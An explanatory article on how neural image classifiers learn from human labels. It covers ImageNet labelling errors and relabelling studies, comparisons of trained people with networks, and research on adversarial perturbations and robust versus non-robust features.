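# Human perception as a standard for what neural networks detect in images

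## How image classifiers learn from human labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship", by giving each category a score. The best classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from large collections of pictures that people have labeled with category names, rather than from programmed descriptions of each category. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers often look at its mistakes, or at pictures that represent its inner workings, and judge by eye. Human perception therefore supplies both the labels a network learns from and much of the evidence about what it learned, though it may suit one of these purposes better than the other.

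### From pixels to scores

A program receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Many networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the picture shows a cat on a sofa, none of those values marks where the cat ends and the sofa begins. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) call the distance between the numbers and the word "cat" the semantic gap in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, the slides of a Stanford course. If the camera moves a little, every pixel changes, though a person still sees the same cat. Cats also curl up, hide in the grass and blend into dead leaves, and there is no obvious way to write a rule by hand that handles all these variations.

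A classifier is a function from the pixel values to the scores, and its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The simplest kind multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, once for each category. Li and colleagues work through an image of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is

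0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

Other weights give a dog score of 437.9 and a ship score of about 61, so the classifier outputs "dog". If the picture is labeled "cat", these weights are bad.

Training improves the network's weights by reducing a measure of error. The usual measure first turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the labelled category scores 3.2 and two others score 5.1 and −1.7, the labelled category gets a probability of about 0.13. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.04, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches one. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs, and a large network has hundreds of millions of them. For each weight, the training procedure computes how the error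 would change if the weight increased slightly, then adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with small batches of pictures until the average error stops falling.

People contribute only one category name per picture. A label such as "cat" doesn't indicate where the cat is, or whether its ears matter more than its fur. Any function of the pixels that helps predict the label reduces the classifier's error, whether or not a person could see what it responds to. Machine-learning researchers call such a function a feature.

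A network with enough weights could memorise its training pictures, so researchers measure accuracy on pictures they held back. They typically split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set, which Li and colleagues tell their students to use only once, at the end. The test pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures, so a high score shows that the rule the network learned works on more pictures of the same kind, but doesn't show what that rule is.

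### ImageNet and the main kinds of network

Much of the research on what classifiers learn uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged by the concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 concepts by August 2014. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a smaller dataset, from the 2012 edition of a competition that drew on the collection. That dataset has 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

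Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers started with category names and then looked for photographs to match. The organisers typed each name into several search engines, along with synonyms and translations into languages such as Chinese and Dutch. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read a definition of the category and mark which of the resulting pictures contained it. Since workers make mistakes and disagree, several voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the category. A good consensus on a Burmese cat might require five people, and a cat far fewer. The organisers collected the validation and test pictures through the same procedure and divided them at random.

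An ImageNet label means that a search suggested a name for the image and a convincing majority of workers confirmed it. Each image has only one label, even if it shows several things, and later audits have disputed many of the labels. Nonetheless, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes ImageNet as still the de facto standard for evaluating visual recognition.

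A convolutional network made ImageNet famous by winning the 2012 competition by a wide margin. This kind of network applies the same small filters across the whole picture because, as LeCun and colleagues explain, a local pattern that appears in one part of an image can appear anywhere. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and pooling steps merge neighbouring responses so that small shifts in position matter less.

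Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained vision transformers on large amounts of data and found that they matched or beat the best convolutional networks of the time.

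Both kinds can learn from category labels, while vision-language models learn from images and text together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known early example, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category and picks the best match, so it doesn't need training on that set of labels. This approach relies less on ImageNet's workers, but people also wrote the text that CLIP learned from.

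Label-trained networks still lead on ImageNet itself. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 31,250 validation pictures from 625 of the categories. EVA-02, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, matched the original label for 90.1% of the pictures. The best vision-language model in their comparison, a version of SigLIP 2, reached 84.1%, and GPT-4o, a general chatbot model from 2024, reached 76.4%.

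### Three uses of human perception

Ground truth is whatever people treat as the correct answer when they check a network or a claim about a network. Human perception serves as ground truth for what an image shows, which cues a network used, and what a unit inside the network detects. A cue is a property of the image, such as an outline, texture or colour, that a viewer can use to recognise what is there. A unit is one element inside the network, or one direction in its internal activity, whose response researchers can measure. These three uses of human perception are easy to confuse because the same people often make all three judgements while looking at the same picture.

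Suppose the workers labelled a photograph of a cat on a lawn "Burmese cat", and the classifier gives the same answer. A researcher computes a heatmap, an overlay meant to mark the regions that led to the answer. It highlights the cat's face, so the researcher concludes that the network used the face. The researcher also finds a unit that responds strongly to this and many other photographs of cats, and names it a cat-face detector.

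Even if the cat is Burmese, as labelled, both of the researcher's conclusions may be wrong. Perhaps most of the training pictures of Burmese cats were taken in gardens, and the score drops sharply when the same cat is pasted onto a carpet. The unit may also respond to other things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a unit in a well-known convolutional network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

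If the owner has papers showing that the cat belongs to another breed, the label is wrong. The researcher could still be right that the network relies on the cat's face, if covering the face sharply lowers the score and changing the grass has no effect, but wrong about what the unit detects. Or the researcher could be right only about the unit's name, if the unit responds to cat faces and to nothing else that anyone tries, but the network's answer depends on the grass because later layers give that unit very little weight.

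The evidence needed to settle a dispute depends on the question. For everyday categories, it's hard to say what could overrule a firm consensus of human viewers, since "cat" is a human word for something people recognise by looking. Breeds are different, because viewers' judgments can be checked against the owner's papers. Which cues a network used is a fact about a machine, so everybody could agree on the answer and be wrong. Researchers can find out by changing the picture and measuring the score. The same is true of what a unit detects.

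Plausible-looking answers mislead most easily in the judgement about cues. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a network that identifies cats by the grass. An accurate heatmap would highlight the grass, so it would do badly on any test that rewards agreement with what people think the network should look at. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, cites earlier experiments in which some heatmap methods were insensitive to the network's weights. Such methods produce much the same map whatever the network has learned, so even a sensible-looking map can't reveal much about what it learned.

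Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this more directly. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue that matched the category: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. Then they trained networks with an extra penalty for heatmaps that strayed from the garment. The share of the heatmap that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer matched the category rose by at most 1.6 points. Better-looking heatmaps therefore went with only slightly less dependence on the cue. Showing the network the garment without its surroundings during training raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, at least where the cue could be cut away, which isn't possible with a tint because it also covers the garment.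 The images are small and artificial, and the cues are cruder than anything in ImageNet, but this also makes the result clear because the experimenters knew what the cue was.

### Two expectations about a successful classifier

A network that gives pictures the same names as people do has plausibly learned to detect what people see. LeCun and colleagues point out that two photographs of Samoyeds, a white wolf-like breed of dog, can differ enormously in their pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds can be nearly alike. A network that names both animals correctly must ignore a great deal of variation and respond to something that stays constant, and the obvious candidate is the animal itself. Their review describes how this might happen, with early layers detecting edges and later ones detecting arrangements of edges, then parts of familiar objects,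 then whole objects.

Cats may form a cluster in the data that any good learner will find, and some evidence fits this view. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on 10 million unlabeled pictures from the internet and found that it had become sensitive to human faces, human bodies and cat faces. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews findings that networks with different designs, data and training goals develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as the networks get larger and better. This similarity doesn't show that the networks agree with people, because networks that learn from similar photographs could all come to rely on the same telltale cue. The same review calls the extent of the match with brains controversial.

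The network may instead have learned to detect something else that tends to appear with the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut. Its examples include networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

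The most popular story of this kind is about a network that seemed to detect tanks in photographs but had actually learned to distinguish the time of day. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, this probably never happened.

Geirhos and colleagues also retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. The experimenters had made what Geirhos and colleagues call the same strategy assumption, that human-like performance implies a human-like method. To avoid this mistake, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule of thumb from animal psychology, that a network shouldn't be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. The rule is a sensible default, but it only places the burden of proof on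 whoever claims the high-level ability. Geirhos and colleagues accept that networks can acquire such abilities.

Neither expectation has to hold in every case, since one network could recognise cats by their faces and cows by their pasture. Olah and colleagues, who lean towards the hopeful side, complain that people in this dispute often lack the words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object. The two detectors respond in nearly the same way to ordinary photographs, but differently to a picture of a cat with the wrong fur. Such pictures are rare unless somebody makes them.

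## How reliable the human labels are

A test score compares a network's answers with the labels, so wrong labels distort it. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, so 99.7% were right. Later audits of the validation pictures, which came from the same procedure, estimated that 6% to 20% of the labels were wrong. The gap probably comes more from the question people answered about each picture than from careless checking.

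### A yes-or-no question

Each ImageNet label began as a search term, which workers could only confirm or reject. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers were also told to ignore clutter and didn't know what the other 999 categories were.

A label can seem correct until it is compared with a better one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school bus labeled "passenger car". Dog breeds are even harder to judge, since ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier and few of the workers who checked the labels can tell them apart. If a search engine returned a picture of the wrong terrier, the workers would probably accept it.

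The question also leaves out everything else in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators name every object in 10,000 validation pictures, and more than a fifth of the pictures showed objects from at least two categories. In nearly a third of those, the ImageNet label didn't match what the annotators considered the main object. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph labeled "picket fence" with a groom, a suit and a gown in the foreground.

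The makers also accidentally put some pictures through their labelling procedure twice. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 validation pictures are also in the training set, identical to the pixel, and that each has a different label there. The makers had apparently removed duplicates within each category but not across categories. Vasudevan and colleagues could check 331 of the training copies against a list of acceptable labels, and about two thirds had a label that also fitted the picture.

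### Counting the wrong labels

Rechecking 50,000 pictures by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used networks to find labels that might be wrong. They examined ten test sets, six of images and four of text or sound. For each set, they used a network's probabilities for items it hadn't trained on to estimate how many labels were wrong. They flagged that many items, starting with those whose given label had a probability furthest below another label's. Five workers saw each flagged picture beside clear examples of both categories and chose the given label, the alternative, both or neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it alone, so pictures that fit both labels were also counted as errors.

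On ImageNet, this method flagged 5,440 pictures, and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. The average error rate across the ten test sets was 3.3%. Among the image sets, the rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 tiny photographs in ten broad categories.

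These figures are minimums, because nobody had checked the unflagged pictures. Northcutt and colleagues therefore had experts review a sample of flagged and unflagged pictures from ImageNet, spending 67 seconds on each picture, compared with five for the workers. The experts found a problem with 16% of the unflagged labels, which put the total near 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the original label and another one both applied, so the original was incomplete rather than false. Excluding such pictures from both groups and weighting the groups by size lowers the total to roughly 9%.

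*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), the newest full recount, found a slightly higher error rate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators, who went through all 50,000 validation pictures and drew a box around each object that stood out. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% of pictures that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures showed objects from several categories, though that figure depends on how closely people look. The annotators first tried to label everything visible, but gave up when they found themselves zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide.

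Beyer and colleagues had relabelled the same pictures six years earlier by a different method. They collected suggestions from several networks, kept the original label where all the networks agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 pictures to crowd workers. Five workers judged each suggestion, seeing up to eight at a time. Guo (2026) compared the two relabellings in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and found that 11.1% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong according to the newer one and 15.7% according to the older. The two agree about whether the original label is right for only 86% of the pictures. These figures imply that about 6% of the labels are wrong according to both relabellings and 14% according to only one. Neither relabelling is purely human, since both sets of annotators saw suggestions from networks.

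### What a score of 94% can mean

Suppose a test has 100 pictures, each with one right answer, and six of the labels are wrong. A network matches 94 of the labels. It may have named all 100 pictures correctly and lost six points because of the bad labels. Or it may have repeated all six wrong labels, in which case it matched only 88 of the good ones and its real accuracy is 88%. If it repeats *k* of the wrong labels and correctly names *r* of the other mislabelled pictures, its real accuracy in percent is

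94 − *k* + *r*, where *k* + *r* is at most 6.

So a network that scores 94% could have a real accuracy anywhere from 88% to 100%. The test also can't rank two networks that both score 94%, since one could be 12 points better than the other. A network that is always right scores exactly 94% on this test, so a higher score, such as 95%, requires matching at least one wrong label.

In the 625 ImageNet categories that Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck, about 14% of the original labels were wrong, so a network that was always right would have scored roughly 86% at most. EVA-02, one of the best-scoring networks, scored 90.1% with the original labels and 90.0% with the new ones, but it was right by both standards on only 84.4% of the pictures. On about 1,800 others, it gave the original label and the annotators rejected it. The annotators had replaced the label on 2,972 pictures in all,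 so EVA-02 repeated the rejected label on about 60% of them.

A network can reproduce errors in the test labels if the errors follow a pattern and its training labels came from the same procedure. Beyer and colleagues found a very specific pattern in pictures labeled "desktop computer". Most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a network that picked any valid label at random would match ImageNet's choice about 30% of the time. Two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned which of the valid labels ImageNet's makers happened to have searched for.

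Some of the 1,800 errors attributed to EVA-02 may be the annotators' mistakes. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to look again at pictures where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and in about half the cases the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. GPT-4o gained more from the corrections than networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Its score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, which cut EVA-02's lead over it from about 14 points to 8.

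Northcutt and colleagues report a larger reversal. Removing the errors they had found barely changed the ranking of 34 networks on ImageNet as a whole. On the pictures with corrected labels, however, the network that had matched the original labels best fell from first place to 29th, and the one that had matched them worst rose to first. This probably overstates the effect, because the corrections all came from the predictions of a network called ResNet-50, and the new leader, ResNet-18, is a smaller version of it.

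When every network disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the networks. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the validation pictures and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. By the newer recount, 61% of these had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a collector of hard pictures would want. Researchers who build tests from networks' failures can therefore pick up labelling errors as well as hard pictures. One such test, ImageNet-Hard, takes some of its pictures from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers.

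### Trained people against networks

Shankar and colleagues tested how well people can do this task if they prepare for it. Three of them first marked each of 182,597 predictions that 72 networks had made on 40,683 pictures as right or wrong, so that a picture could have several right answers. Five of them then studied the 1,000 categories and labelled 2,000 pictures themselves. Half came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers had followed ImageNet's procedure. The labellers could consult a guide they had written and 100 training pictures per category, and typically took 26 seconds per picture.

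On the ImageNet half, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. On inanimate objects, the people scored between 97.0% and 99.1%, and that network scored 95.0%. The people's overall scores on ImageNetV2 were within a point of their scores on ImageNet, while the networks' scores fell by between five and eight points. All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Three of the five had helped to write the answer key, and they took the test after a break of at least six months. The other two hadn't seen the pictures before, and both scored higher than the best network.

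By 2022 the networks had caught up with the best human labeller. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 apparent mistakes that a vision transformer made on the pictures with several accepted answers. In 298 cases the network was right, the label was wrong or the answer was unclear. About 40% of the other 378 were major mistakes, which anyone who understood the categories would find obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough. On the 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the earlier contest, with updated labels, this network scored 97.8% and a second one 98.6%, while the best human labeller scored 97.4%. That person scored slightly higher than the better network on objects (99.0% to 98.8%) but lower on living things (95.4% to 98.4%).

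The panel looked only at pictures where a network had disagreed with the labels. It therefore missed any wrong label that the network had repeated, so the review could raise the network's score but not lower it. In the example of the 100 pictures, this kind of review finds *r* and misses *k*.

### Mistakes, ambiguous pictures and conventions

CIFAR-10 contains a picture of a frog labeled "cat", a mistake that anyone who looks at the picture can correct.

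Shankar and colleagues also describe a photograph of a shoreline, labeled "lakeshore", that could equally show the sea. There is a right answer, which the photographer presumably knows, but the picture doesn't contain enough information to determine it. A network that answers "seashore" has made a reasonable guess, and a person wouldn't do better by looking longer.

A different problem is that the boundary between two categories can be unclear. In the example that gives Vasudevan and colleagues' paper its title, an unbaked bagel was labeled "dough" and the network classified it as "bagel". Even someone who knew everything about the object would have to decide when dough becomes a bagel before they could say which answer was right. Some categories have no boundary at all, such as ImageNet's separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

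Volkov and colleagues kept running into questions of this kind, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. They rewrote category definitions during the work and eventually marked toys, drawings and reflections separately. Vasudevan's panel defined each category by its validation pictures, even where these clashed with the panel's own definitions. That's a fair way to score a network trained on ImageNet, but it makes the labels partly correct by definition, because "dough" then means whatever ImageNet's makers put in that category.

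Annotators can sometimes identify what a picture alone doesn't make clear by finding out where it came from. Volkov's team changed the label "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. The new label is better, but it is based on the photograph's source rather than on what people could see in it.

### Taking a vote or keeping every answer

More votes per picture would remove some of these errors. If five people choose independently between two names and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if each is right only 30% of the time, because the animal looks like a more familiar one, the majority is right 16% of the time, which is worse than one person choosing alone. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels on fine distinctions.

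Beyer and colleagues tested majority voting on their own data against the labels that five computer-vision experts had given 256 pictures. About 91% of the labels that won a majority were right, but the vote recovered only 72% of all the right labels. They got better results by estimating each worker's reliability. For animals, they also counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote, because it was sometimes based on expert websites.

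Another option is to keep all the answers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 for each, from people who chose among the ten categories. About 30% of the pictures accounted for most of the uncertainty. By Guo's count, the most common answer differs from the official label for only 0.8% of all the test pictures. Human labels are therefore quite reliable for broad everyday categories, even though these pictures are just 32 pixels wide.

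The disagreements were also informative. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network to reproduce the proportions of human answers instead of a single label. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to be less like the training pictures. In another experiment, networks trained on each picture's own proportions predicted human answers to new pictures better than networks trained on the average for each category. So people's answers reflected something about the individual picture, not just general resemblances between categories such as cats and dogs.

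Keeping every answer works for the shoreline and the unbaked bagel, where people's disagreement reflects ambiguity in the image. It doesn't help with dog breeds, because fifty people who can't tell a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, may split evenly whichever dog is in the picture. A network that always identified the breed correctly and with certainty would then score worse against their answers than one that gave each breed a probability of one half.

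## Small pixel changes that alter a network's answer

A network can also fail on a clear picture whose label nobody disputes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that people couldn't tell the new versions from the originals. The network had classified the originals correctly, but it classified the altered versions as ostriches. An adversarial image is one designed to make a network give an answer that people would call wrong, and the change to its pixel values is called a perturbation. The perturbation looks like faint noise, so people can't tell by looking at it what the network responded to.

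### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights by calculating how each one affects the error. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and make the same calculation for the pixels. The result is the gradient, a list of the rates at which the error would change as each pixel value increased. Moving every pixel in the direction that raises the error makes the right answer less likely.

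Szegedy and colleagues used a slow search for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. But a single step is often enough, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

perturbation = ε × sign(gradient)

The sign is +1 where the error rises with the pixel value and −1 where the error falls as the pixel value rises, so every value changes by the same amount, ε (epsilon). Epsilon is the most a perturbation may change any one pixel value. When Goodfellow and colleagues set it to the smallest difference that a standard image file can store, the network's answer for a photograph changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

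Later attacks usually take many smaller steps. After each one, the attacker recomputes the gradient and reduces any pixel change larger than epsilon to epsilon. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the error for that label instead of raising the error for the right one. Some experiments limit the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) rather than the change to each pixel.

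Researchers usually set epsilon, the limit on how much each pixel can change, small enough that a person should still see the same thing in the altered picture, instead of asking viewers to judge each one. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that image files discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range of pixel values, so a classifier shouldn't depend on them. For handwritten digits, they allowed changes of a quarter of the range, which are easy to see but leave the digits readable.

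### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, whose scores are just weighted sums of the pixel values. Suppose it takes the 150,528 values of a standard picture, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its weights have a typical size of 0.01. An attacker who raises each value by 1/255 where the weight is positive, and lowers it by 1/255 where the weight is negative, shifts the score by

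150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Adding 5.9 to one category's score multiplies its odds against any other category by more than 360, whereas adding 0.015 barely changes them. This is why networks can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on perturbations that nobody can see. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly.

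Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of the perturbed ones. The best perturbation for such a classifier is the pattern of signs of its weights, which a person wouldn't guess had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, come close because designers choose components that make training easy. When a deep network and a linear classifier both got a perturbed digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The strict version of this explanation is probably false. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its perturbed version don't lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the response bends more often in the direction of the perturbation than in a random direction. However,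 the sum above still works if the error keeps rising in roughly the direction that the gradient gave, even if the response isn't perfectly straight.

The sum explains how a tiny perturbation can have a large effect, but not why a network's weights line up with patterns that people can't see. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label".

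### Robust and non-robust features

The patterns may instead be real differences between photographs of cats and dogs, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call any function of the pixels a feature, whether or not it helps to predict the label, and scale its values to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Let the label *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let *f*(*x*) be the feature's value for the image *x*.

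- A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over the images is positive, so that its value tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that test, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its agreement with the label.

Suppose one feature measures how furry the animal looks and another measures a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Both average +0.6 for cats and −0.6 for dogs. If a perturbation within epsilon can shift the fur feature by at most 0.1, that feature's agreement with the label falls no lower than 0.5, so it is robust. If the same perturbation can shift the pattern feature by 2, that feature's agreement can fall to −1.4, and it then indicates the wrong animal.

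Ordinary training does not favor fur over the other feature, since both reduce the error equally on unperturbed pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial images a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because the limit on the perturbation reflects which pictures people consider alike.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To test whether the perturbations carry useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels looked wrong. They first trained a network on ordinary pictures. Then they chose a new label for each training picture, perturbed the picture until the network gave that label, and stored it under that label. For example, a picture of a bird with an invisible perturbation was labeled as a cat. They trained a second network from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels.

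In one version of the training set, the researchers chose each new label at random. In the other, they always used the next category in the list, so every image labeled "cat" was a perturbed picture of a bird. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a form of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
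| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A person who learned from the last training set would do worse, because they would learn to call birds "cat" and get nearly every test picture wrong. The second network was trained on the same bird pictures but correctly classified many real cats.

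Only the perturbation connected the pictures labelled "cat" with real cats. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if the perturbation had merely exploited an accident of the first network, such as a large weight on a pattern unrelated to cats, the second network would have learned that this pattern means "cat". That would not have helped it classify ordinary photographs. It did well on them, so the perturbations must have contained something that real cats also have.

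The same idea may explain why perturbations transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another, even one with a different design or different training pictures. If both networks learned the same non-robust features, reversing those features would fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned the most from them were also the ones the first network's perturbations fooled most often.

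### Leaks and bugs

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of the random version's 88 percentage points of accuracy to robust features that left faint traces in the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation that can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero before the perturbation and 0.1 afterwards, which makes it a weak but correct cue. If every picture labelled "cat" started as a dog, the feature would average −0.9 after the perturbation and would mislead any network that relied on it. The version with the next label is therefore better evidence, despite its lower scores.

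A more serious objection is that some perturbations carry no useful features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed such perturbations for CIFAR-10. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design, then looked for perturbations that would make the target give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. With epsilon at 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones. However, they produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ones.

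Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next label in the list. A network trained on his special perturbations got only 2.5% of the ordinary test pictures right. It gave the next label for 75.9% of them, which is what a person would have learned to do. A network trained on ordinary perturbations got 23.7% right and gave the next label for 40.4%, so the visible content of the pictures had more influence here than the perturbations did. When Nakkiran limited the overall size of the perturbation instead, the perturbations had more influence, and the network got 33.2% right and gave the next label for 27.3%. The accuracy evidently depends a good deal on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

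He also showed that a network can be fragile even when the pictures contain no fragile pattern. His pictures were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels flipped. A simple rule separates the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network that trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after changes of just 0.01. A network that stopped training early was robust. In this case, the labelling errors caused the weakness, because the network had to bend its rule sharply to fit them.

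Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. They meant to claim only that many perturbations rely on useful features, not that all do, so fixing the bugs won't remove the problem. They point out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer predicts. His complaint about their definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, someone can define another function that agrees with it on every real picture but differs greatly on pictures nearby. Every set of pictures therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition, and the definition alone can't separate facts about cats from facts about the functions a network uses. The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence than the definition, because a second network has to learn the pattern independently.

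In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two kinds of perturbation are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights, recorded how far a perturbation moved the copies' average probabilities, and divided this by the usual distance between ordinary pictures of the two categories. A value near zero means the perturbation barely changed the copies' average probabilities, which suggests a bug in the original network. A value of one means it changed them as much as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog typically would.

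On CIFAR-10, 64% of the successful perturbations had a value below 0.1 when epsilon was 1/255, falling to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore rely largely on bugs, while larger ones nearly always change something that the other copies also use. The two kinds also differed in how well they survived small rotations, crops and colour changes. Ordinary perturbed pictures kept their false label 95% of the time, but those made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time, and the network usually returned to the right answer.

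Crawford and colleagues also repeated the original relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, so the main result holds. Their measure is flawed because networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, could share a quirk that has nothing to do with cats, and that quirk would count as a feature.

### A test with other training methods

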